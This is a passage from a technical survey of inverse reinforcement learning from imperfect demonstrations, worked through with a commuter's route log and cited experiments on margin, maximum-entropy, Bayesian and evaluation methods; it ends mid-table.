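Ratliff and colleagues first tried the method on satellite images. After training on one example path that followed a road, the planner kept to roads in a different area. After training on one that stayed among trees, it stayed hidden. They then used laser scans from a helicopter to compare the method with two alternatives. A classifier that predicted the demonstrator's next move was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor paths, because each path contains many moves. Costs assigned by hand looked sensible on the map but also led to significantly worse paths.

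Recent work on inverse optimisation, the more general problem of inferring an objective from decisions, uses nearly the same update. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) drops the loss term and updates the estimate along the difference between the features of the decision that is optimal under the current estimate and those of the observed decision. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) bounds the learner's number of mistakes in terms of the margin between the best decision and the others. For general integer programs, the guaranteed margin is positive but exponentially small in the number of dimensions, so the number of mistakes is finite but the bound on it can be very large.

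### What slack does with mistakes

Slack was the first margin-based treatment of suboptimality. It can be applied to the 100 mixed trips by treating each trip as a separate example, with a loss of 1 for any route other than the one the commuter took that day. If λ is small, the best weights are (0.25, 0.75), the same as for a commuter who always takes Park Road. Park Road then scores 1.75 and the other two routes score 0.75 each, so the 72 Park Road trips need no slack and the other 28 need 2 each. Bringing the three scores closer together would reduce the slack on those 28 trips, but would add more on the 72.

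This improves on the exact inequalities, which allowed only zero weights, and on feature matching, which copied the log. The app's reward now favours Park Road and ranks the tunnel second, at 1.25.

However, the method works here only because the commuter took one route on more than half the trips. If no route had a majority, the best weights would be zero. As long as Park Road has a majority and λ is small enough, the weights stay at (0.25, 0.75) however the other trips are divided, so the method uses little of the information in the frequencies. For example, the weights would be the same if the commuter had taken Back Street 18 times and the Highway 10 times. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, shrinks the weights to (0.11, 0.33) but leaves their ratio unchanged.

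Slack also cannot reveal an error that the demonstrator makes every time. If the nervous driver takes Park Road every day, the log satisfies the constraints without slack.

### Playing against the worst reward

Abbeel and Ng's bound holds in both directions, so a learner that matches a poor demonstrator will be almost equally poor. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to do better when the analyst knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. After reversing the bad features, they can assume that every weight is at least zero and that the weights add up to 1. The learner then looks for the mixed policy ψ that achieves

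v* = max over ψ, min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights least favourable to it. Those weights fall entirely on the feature where the learner has gained least, so the learner tries to make its smallest gain as large as possible.

The value of the game, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the weights are chosen before the learner's policy. The learner can then choose an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator under them.

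Assume that the commuter likes both speed and quiet, in unknown proportions. Always taking Park Road changes the average scores by −0.26 for speed and +0.46 for quiet. Always taking the Highway changes them by +1.74 and −1.54. Mixing 82% Park Road with 18% Highway gives

- speed: 0.82 × (−0.26) + 0.18 × 1.74 = 0.10
- quiet: 0.82 × 0.46 + 0.18 × (−1.54) = 0.10

No other mixture guarantees a larger gain. The learner has moved the ten Back Street trips to Park Road and left the rest alone, which makes the commuter better off by 0.10 for any permitted weights. Taking Back Street was therefore a mistake under all permitted weights. Whether the Highway trips were also mistakes depends on how much the commuter values speed. If the true weights are (0.25, 0.75), the commuter's log is worth 1.47, the mixture 1.57 and always taking Park Road 1.75. The method has then closed a little over a third of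 the gap between the log and always taking Park Road.

To find the mixture, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights and compute the best policy for them. They then reduce each feature's weight according to how well that policy did on it compared with the demonstrator, so the next policy is computed with more emphasis on the features where the last one did worst. The final answer mixes the policies from all rounds equally. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) later used a linear program to obtain a single policy instead of a mixture, without the repeated reweighting. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that such methods are designed to find a good policy, not to recover the reward itself.

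Syed and Schapire tested the game on a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
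| | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the fast demonstrator, the learner could not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the reward might have depended only on speed. With the bad demonstrator, it got the same results as with none, so the improvement came from the signs that the analyst supplied.

Those signs and the list of features have to be right. The commuter in the earlier example takes Back Street every day because of the nursery. Park Road is better by 1 on both speed and quiet, so the game's solution is to take Park Road every day, which never reaches the nursery. Feature matching would have copied the commuter and got the child there. If the analyst is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces the value of the game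 to zero, and the learner goes back to matching the demonstrator.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to training language models on answers written by experts. A mathematics question may have millions of acceptable solutions, and the model needs to produce only one. The usual method, maximum likelihood, trains the model to reproduce how often experts give each answer. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail when all we know is that the rule for judging answers belongs to a limited class. Their learner instead aims to match the expert's score, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If the expert is always right, that number grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall, compared with 1/ε² under Syed and Schapire's analysis.

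### Prior beliefs and individual trips

Knowing the signs is one kind of prior knowledge. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, allow the analyst to supply a rough guess ĉ at the whole function, which they write as a cost to minimise. They choose the cost function c that minimises

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (demonstrator's expected cost − lowest achievable cost)

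with both expected costs calculated under c. The second part is the suboptimality gap. A large α favours the guess, and a small one favours the demonstrator.

An experiment applied this approach to a shop's decisions about how much stock to order. The demonstrator greatly overestimated the cost of holding stock and kept too little.

| | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
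| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Demonstrator's values | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Analyst's guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. This is a good result from a poor demonstrator, but the analyst's guess was already much closer to the true values than the demonstrator's were. The learned holding cost was further from the true value than the analyst's guess. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

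Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, question the goal of matching or beating a demonstrator's average. People often settle for behaviour that is good enough, and their standards vary with skill, fatigue and circumstances. A learner that beats the average can still fall short of many individual demonstrations. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the learner with each demonstration on each feature, and penalise it unless it wins by a margin:

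penalty = max( 0, αₖ × (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1 )

where αₖ sets the size of the margin for feature k. Demonstrations that the learner beats comfortably have no influence, so the poor ones drop out without any model of how the mistakes arose. In experiments with human and synthetic demonstrations, the resulting policies matched or beat individual demonstrations on every feature much more often than existing methods did.

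For the commuter, Park Road is at least as good on both features as 82 of the 100 logged trips. The game's mixture, which sometimes takes the Highway, is at least as good on both in only about 70% of random comparisons, although its average is better on both. However, Shah and colleagues also have to know whether higher or lower values are better for each feature.

### Demonstrations that cover few states

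All these methods need an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectation. In a large, highly stochastic environment, a few trajectories may give a very poor estimate. Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, identify two further problems. The recorded trajectories are finite, while the learner compares them with policies that run forever, and a simple average does not use the learner's model of the environment's dynamics.

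One remedy for incomplete demonstrations is to complete the demonstrator's policy. The completed policy must take the demonstrator's action in every state that appears in the data, and it takes the best actions under the current reward weights in all other states. The learner computes this policy's features from the known transition probabilities and uses them in Maximum Margin Planning in place of the average features of the demonstrations.

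The weights now affect both sides of the comparison, so the objective is no longer convex and the learner may get stuck in a local minimum. The number of possible minima falls as the data cover more states, and the objective becomes convex when they cover every state. Each round also takes twice the computation because the learner has to plan twice.

Boularias and Chaib-Draa tested this on grids with ten trajectories of 50 steps each. The figures are average rewards per step.

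| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Planning with simple averages | Planning with completed policy | Copying nearest known states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.4672 | 0.0000 | 0.4678 | 0.4635 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.3988 | 0.0537 | 0.3828 | 0.4062 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.5916 | 0.0122 | 0.5252 | 0.5876 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.3102 | 0.0974 | 0.0514 | 0.2814 |

Completing the policy usually raised performance from near-total failure to close to the demonstrator's. It did not help in the last case, where every square had its own feature and the data contained no information about the reward in unvisited squares. Copying the action from the nearest known squares worked well in every case, so these grids provide little evidence that a reward function is needed.

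Copying did badly in a simulated car race, a harder test because neighbouring positions on a track can require different actions. Simple averages worked well enough for Maximum Margin Planning when every race began at the same place. They failed when the starting position was random, while the completed policy was nearly optimal. The linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire failed on both tracks, with or without completion. It assumes that more of each feature is better, but one feature was hitting obstacles.

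To complete the policy, Boularias and Chaib-Draa's version of Maximum Margin Planning also relies on the strong assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal and always takes the same action in a given state. The commuter took three different routes from the same state, so the learner would have no basis for choosing which one to treat as fixed.

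## Probabilistic models of imperfect choice

A probabilistic method allows for mistakes by giving every action a probability under each candidate reward function. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. The probability of those actions, treated as a function of the reward, is called the likelihood. A trip on Back Street lowers the likelihood of many weights but doesn't rule any of them out.

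The usual source of these probabilities is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. For a single decision,

P(a) = exp(β w·φ(a)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions and β sets how sharply the demonstrator favours the better ones. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log( P(a) / P(b) ) = β w·(φ(a) − φ(b))

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. The commuter's 100 trips supply two of these:

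- Park Road against the Highway: log(72/18) = 1.39 = β(2w_quiet − 2w_speed)
- Park Road against Back Street: log(72/10) = 1.97 = β(w_speed + w_quiet)

The solution is β·w = (0.64, 1.33), so quiet matters about twice as much as speed. Under exact optimality, both weights had to be zero, because the commuter would use all three routes only if they tied. Here the weights are inferred from the uneven shares of trips, including the split among the minority trips, which the slack in Maximum Margin Planning ignored. If the commuter had taken the Highway 10 times and Back Street 18 times, the weights would be (0.20, 1.19).

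With β = 1, Park Road scores 3.31, the planned tunnel 2.61, the Highway 1.92 and Back Street 1.33. The model predicts that the tunnel will attract 26% of trips once it opens. Trip counts after the opening could prove the model wrong, but the existing log can't, because two weights can reproduce any split among the three existing routes as long as each gets some trips.

### What β can and cannot express

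Suppose the weights stay fixed and only β changes. The shares then move between pure chance and near-perfect choice.

| β relative to the fitted value | Highway | Park Road | Back Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 92% | 2% |

The data determine only the product of β and the weights. A commuter with β = 1 and weights (0.64, 1.33) produces the same log as one with β = 2 and weights (0.32, 0.67), who cares half as much about each feature but is twice as sensitive to differences in reward. Both commuters have the same ranking of routes and the same ratio of weights, but the suboptimality gap is 0.45 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Many methods set β to 1, so the weights they estimate include the factor β. When several demonstrators share one reward function, a learner can still compare their values of β.

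The model accounts for random errors, which become less likely as the difference in reward grows, but not for systematic ones. Suppose the commuter becomes nervous about merging, and 16 of the 18 Highway trips move to Park Road. The fitted weights change to (0.14, 2.03), which describe someone who hardly cares about speed. Lowering β does not help, because it makes every error more common, not just avoidance of the Highway.

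### Maximum entropy over trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reached the same exponential form from a different starting point in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They kept Abbeel and Ng's goal of matching the demonstrator's features and asked which of the many matching distributions to choose.

With three routes, only one mixture matches the commuter's averages of 1.26 for speed and 1.54 for quiet. Suppose instead that the tunnel had been open all along and the app had kept only those two averages. The tunnel's scores lie halfway between the Highway's and Park Road's, so its share could be anything from 0 to 36%, with the Highway and Park Road each giving up half of it. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

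H = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

where τ is a trajectory. This choice adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the features require. In the example it gives the tunnel 21% of the trips.

To find the distribution in general, let f(τ) be the total of each feature along τ. We maximise H subject to two constraints: the average of f(τ) must equal the observed average f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attaching multipliers w and c to the constraints and setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

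−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + c = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers play the part of reward weights, with β absorbed into them. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The derivation is an argument about how to choose a model when the data leave it open. It is not evidence that people choose this way.

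The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − log Z(w). The slope of log Z(w) is the average of f(τ) under the model, so the gradient is

observed features − expected features = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on that feature. With zero weights, the model predicts that the commuter will use the three routes equally, for average scores of (1.33, 1) on speed and quiet. The gradient is (−0.07, 0.54), so the first step raises the weight on quiet and slightly lowers the weight on speed. After a full step, the gradient becomes (0.28, 0.17), and the weight on speed starts to rise. Repeated steps lead to weights of (0.64, 1.33).

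When transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. At the maximum, the model's expected features match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of performing as well as the demonstrator still holds. Their algorithm ended with zero weights for the commuter's log, but maximum entropy reproduces the log with weights that an app can use for planning. The app can then recommend Park Road every day instead of copying the trips on Back Street.

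A real road map has too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, computing for each state the total weight of all the ways to continue. The probability of an action is the share of that weight from continuations that begin with it. A forward pass then computes the model's expected number of visits to each state, which gives the expected features.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

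Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on 20% of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

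| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% |

One kind of Boltzmann model assigns probabilities to whole routes, and the other assigns them to the choices at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses separately at each junction splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. On the way back, the forks fall in different places and the percentages change. This dependence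 on where the forks fall is known as label bias, and it means that the best route may not be the most probable.

The whole-route model's improvements over the other models were statistically significant, but its share of matched distance was only about one percentage point higher than the best junction model's. As in Abbeel and Ng's driving test, there was no true reward to compare the results with.

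### Random outcomes and causal entropy

Road networks are nearly deterministic, so a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For environments where actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of its outcomes. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it can be very inaccurate.

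A driver can take a main road, which is always worth 1, or a shortcut across a railway. The shortcut is worth 3 when the crossing is open and −5 when it is closed, and each happens half the time. Its average worth is therefore −1, so a sensible driver usually avoids it. The trajectory model gives the shortcut a weight of 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻⁵ = 10.0, compared with e¹ = 2.7 for the main road, and so predicts that the driver will take it 79% of the time. The prediction is this high because the model treats the open crossing almost as something the driver can choose. If the driver takes the shortcut only 12% of the time, a learner using this model has to explain that rate by adding a dislike of the shortcut worth 3.3 points.

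Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the entropy itself. The entropy of a trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the demonstrator's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the part from the choices:

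H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

(Gleave and Toyer added the discounting.) "Causal" means that each action depends only on what has already happened. Maximising this entropy while matching the demonstrator's features leads to the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The first line sums over next states and the second over actions. At the last step of a task there is no next state, so Q is the reward and the policy is the single-decision formula. One step earlier, the average V of the next states counts as part of the reward, and so on back to the start. In the railway example, Q is −1 for the shortcut and 1 for the main road, and the predicted share for the shortcut is 12%.

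These equations compute V as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the Q values, whereas an ordinary planner uses the largest Q. For the commuter, the best route has a Q of 3.31, but V is 3.64. V equals the average reward of the commuter's trips, 2.86, plus the entropy of the choices, 0.78. The model demonstrator therefore maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising.

Learning repeats three steps:

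1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current weights.
2. Follow the resulting policy forward to compute its expected features.
3. Move the weights in the direction of observed minus expected features.

Gleave and Toyer show that this is also maximum likelihood, at least when there are enough demonstrations for their outcomes to reflect the true transition probabilities. With the likelihood view, a neural network can replace w·φ. The feature-matching argument no longer applies in that case, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well.

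Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the trajectory-based one on a pursuit game in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better across six versions of the game.

They also tested it on suboptimal demonstrations, using five simulated helicopter flights of 100 steps each, generated by adding noise to a good hovering controller's actions. Maximum Margin Planning learned a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller derived from the causal-entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. However, the noise was of the random kind that the model assumes.

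### A distribution over reward functions

Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights, however little data there is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every reward function. They start from a prior P(R), which expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any data, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)) ]

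The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the result is the posterior. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, so this demonstrator may choose a suboptimal action now but evaluates each action as if all later choices will be optimal. In the soft Bellman equations, the value accounts for future suboptimal choices. The two models are equivalent for the commuter, who makes only one decision.

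A posterior shows how uncertain the estimated weights are, which the maximum-likelihood weights alone do not. Suppose the log contains only ten trips: two on the Highway, seven on Park Road and one on Back Street. The maximum-likelihood weights are (0.66, 1.29), almost the same as for 100 trips. With a flat prior on β·w, the posterior gives about a 7% chance that the commuter dislikes speed and a 3.5% chance that the tunnel would suit them better than Park Road. After 100 trips, both chances are below 0.1%. An app could use these figures to decide when to ask the commuter a question.

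If five trips were all on Park Road, maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate. Scaling up any weights that make Park Road the best route always improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit. A prior that limits the size of the weights prevents this, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace prior for tasks where most states have a reward near zero, and a Beta prior for tasks with a few valuable goals. In a set of dungeon games, they found that a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards gave more accurate rewards than generic priors did. They also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, so its penalty on non-zero rewards was already a prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian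 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier algorithms also amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood.

The most probable reward can be a poor summary when the posterior has several separate peaks. The learner can instead use the mean reward to choose a policy. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore loses the least value on average, and the learner has to plan only once.

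Computing that mean exactly is rarely possible, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples drawn with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts every change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts any other with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over many steps, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. To reduce computation, it keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when a proposed reward function makes a different policy optimal.

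They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases, the posterior mean gave more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. A planner with a short horizon makes systematic errors, so the Boltzmann model can give better results than assuming perfect optimality even when it describes the demonstrator's errors incorrectly.

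The main drawback of Bayesian methods is the computation they require. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated these methods only in relatively simple environments, while causal-entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots with many joints. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a faster sampler called ValueWalk and compares it with PolicyWalk and other methods on several control tasks.

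### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) compare each demonstration only with slight variations of it, so they can learn from a driver who takes every bend perfectly but follows a poor route. They began with the problem of computing Z(w) when states and actions are continuous. Z(w) is then an integral over all possible trajectories, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

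Let r(u) be the total reward of a sequence of actions u. Levine and Koltun approximate r near the demonstration with a quadratic function, which turns the integral into a standard one. The log-likelihood becomes

L = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where g is the slope of r at the demonstration, H is its matrix of second derivatives, |−H| is the determinant of −H, and d is the number of action variables. At a peak of r, the slope is zero and H is negative, so the first term penalises rewards that put the demonstration away from a peak. The second term favours steep peaks. With one action, the formula is the log-density of a normal distribution around the peak, with a variance of 1 divided by the steepness. If a driver takes a bend 2 km/h away from the best speed, the most likely steepness is 1/2² = 0.25. Small errors thus suggest that the driver cares a lot about getting the speed right,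 or has a high β.

Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated navigation task with between 4 and 64 demonstrations. They evaluated each learned reward by planning globally optimal paths for it. Their method converged to the correct policy even when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. Ordinary maximum entropy did not converge to it with any number of demonstrations, partly because it had to divide the continuous space into a grid.

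They also trained the method on people driving a simulated car in three styles and compared the resulting paths with drives they had left out of training.

| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind others | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
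| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The styles are easy to tell apart, though the learned tailgater is 18 km/h too slow. The method needs smooth features and deterministic dynamics. It also loses information when a demonstration is the best possible, because it never compares the chosen route with distant alternatives. It would not work for the commuter, whose routes are three separate options with nothing in between.

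### Current methods built on the same model

Most recent work keeps the Boltzmann choice rule and changes the setting or the computation. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the rule to populations so large that each agent responds to the crowd as a whole. Its method selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's long-run average features.

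Rawat and Rust describe several methods that don't require knowing the transition probabilities. GLADIUS (2025) trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the average V of the next state. Subtracting the discounted second estimate from the first gives the reward. Log-odds determine only the differences between Q values, so GLADIUS also needs to know the reward of one action in each state. A 2025 estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt learns the long-run totals of the features directly from recorded transitions, then fits the weights by maximum likelihood.

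Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used an adversarial method to study people deciding whether to continue with a serialised story. The method trains one model to imitate the demonstrator and another to distinguish the imitation from the real record. They fixed the scale's zero point by assuming that leaving the story is worth nothing. Rawat and Rust add that relatively little work has yet adapted these methods to people who are not fully rational, or distinguished an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

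## How the accuracy of a recovered reward is measured

Researchers can't directly observe a real commuter's reward function, so they usually test IRL methods on simulated demonstrators whose reward they chose. Suppose the 100 trips came from a simulated Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1, whose true weights are the fitted ones, (0.64, 1.33). A learner that has only the log may return different weights, and how much the difference matters depends on what we compare.

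### Distance between the numbers

The simplest measure treats each reward function as a list of numbers. With R̂ for the learned reward and R for the true one, the distance is

√( Σ ( R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) )² )

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Choi and Kim show how badly this can mislead, using a standard test called the Tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize, and does not know which is which. Before opening a door it can listen as often as it likes, at a small cost, and each time it has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side.

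| Reward function | Listening | Right door | Tiger's door | Distance from true | True value of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Smaller prize | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Paid listening | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

Reducing the prize does not change the best policy. Rewarding the agent for listening changes when it is best to open a door, and the resulting policy loses nearly half the value, even though this reward function is closer to the true one.

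The measure can fail even more completely, because two almost identical reward functions can rank all policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward function multiplied by a tiny number and the negative of that product.

### Agreement with the demonstrator

Learned behaviour accuracy compares actions instead of rewards. It is the share of the demonstrator's recorded actions that the learned policy π̂ reproduces:

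(number of recorded pairs (s, a) with π̂(s) = a) / (number of recorded pairs)

The share of the demonstrator's actions that the learned policy matches can be measured without knowing the true reward. Any weights that make Park Road the best route match 72% of the choices in the commuter's log, and no fixed choice of route can do better. The other 28% comes from the commuter's inconsistency, so the percentage means little unless we know how consistent the demonstrator was. The measure also counts every action equally. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies that differ in only one state can produce very different results if the right action there is crucial to the task.

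A model that gives probabilities can instead be scored on actions left out of the training data. The usual score is the average log-likelihood of those n actions:

(1/n) Σ log π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. On new trips in the same proportions as the log, the true weights score −0.78, while guessing evenly among the routes scores −1.10. Unlike learned behaviour accuracy, this score depends on how often the commuter uses each of the less popular routes. However, a deterministic policy scores minus infinity if the demonstrator ever acts differently.

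A wrong reward can also predict behavior better than the true one. On further trips by the commuter who had become nervous about merging, the fitted weights of (0.14, 2.03) score −0.42, higher than the true weights' −0.55, so choosing the reward that predicts best would select the wrong weights.

### Value lost under the true reward

Inverse learning error measures what the mistakes cost. If π* is the best policy under the true reward, the error is

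V(π*) − V(π̂)

with both values calculated under the true reward. Shahryari (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observations*, credits this measure to Choi and Kim. In a problem with many states, V is a list with one value per starting state, and the error is the size of the difference between the two lists.

Arora and Doshi compare π̂ with the demonstrator's actual policy instead of π*. The two versions can differ only when the demonstrator is suboptimal. The commuter's log is worth 2.86 per trip, and always taking Park Road is worth 3.31. A learner that recommends Park Road every day has an error of 0 against the best policy and 0.45 against the commuter, so Arora and Doshi's version penalises it for improving on the demonstrator. For suboptimal demonstrators, it makes more sense to measure error against the best policy and report the demonstrator's suboptimality gap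 as well.

The learned policy also has to be compared with the demonstrator's policy under the true reward. In one of Choi and Kim's tests, in which a simulated rover collected rocks, the two policies were equally good under the learned reward, but the learned policy was worse by 13.42 under the true reward.

Computing π̂ requires planning, and a correct reward will look bad if the planning program optimises it poorly, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

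When a task has a clear goal, researchers can count successes. In Shahryari's experiments, a robot hides in a room, listens to another robot patrolling the hallway to learn its routine, then tries to reach a goal without being seen. A success rate is easy to understand and does not require a complete true reward, but it depends on the planner and the hardware as well as on the learned reward. It also misses any fault that the definition of success leaves out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A language model had written that robot's reward, but a success rate would also miss the same fault in a reward learned from demonstrations.

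### Performance after a change

A reward function is supposed to carry over to new situations, but testing it only where the demonstrator acted gives little evidence of whether it does. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three.

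Closing Park Road for repairs creates the same situation for the commuter. The best remaining route is the Highway, which is worth 0.59 more than Back Street. A commuter who plans with the weights (−0.43, 1) from Ng and Russell's third algorithm loses no value while Park Road is open, but takes Back Street once it closes.

This kind of test is more demanding than repeating the original task, but it covers only the changes that somebody thought to try, and each change requires planning again. These limits led Gleave and colleagues to look for a distance between reward functions that would avoid the problem in the Tiger example.

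### EPIC

Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then compares the two standard forms in a way that ignores scale. The standard form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here the reward may also depend on the next state s′. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the analyst chooses, and E is the average over them.

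The petrol station on Park Road shows how this removes shaping. Giving the station a potential of 10 added 9 to the reward for the leg that arrives there and subtracted 10 from the reward for every leg that leaves. The first term inside the brackets is the discounted average reward for leaving s′. For the arriving leg, this term falls by 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the bonus. The second term cancels the 10 subtracted from each leg that leaves, and the third cancels the shaping that remains in the averages.

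The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

A distance of 0 means the standard forms are perfectly correlated, and 1 means they are exact opposites. The commuter makes one decision from one state, so the standard form is each route's reward minus the average reward of the three routes. The table compares five sets of weights with the true ones. All five make Park Road the best route, so they match 72% of the trips and have an inverse learning error of zero on the current roads.

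| Learned weights | Where they come from | Direct distance | Loss if Park Road closes | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
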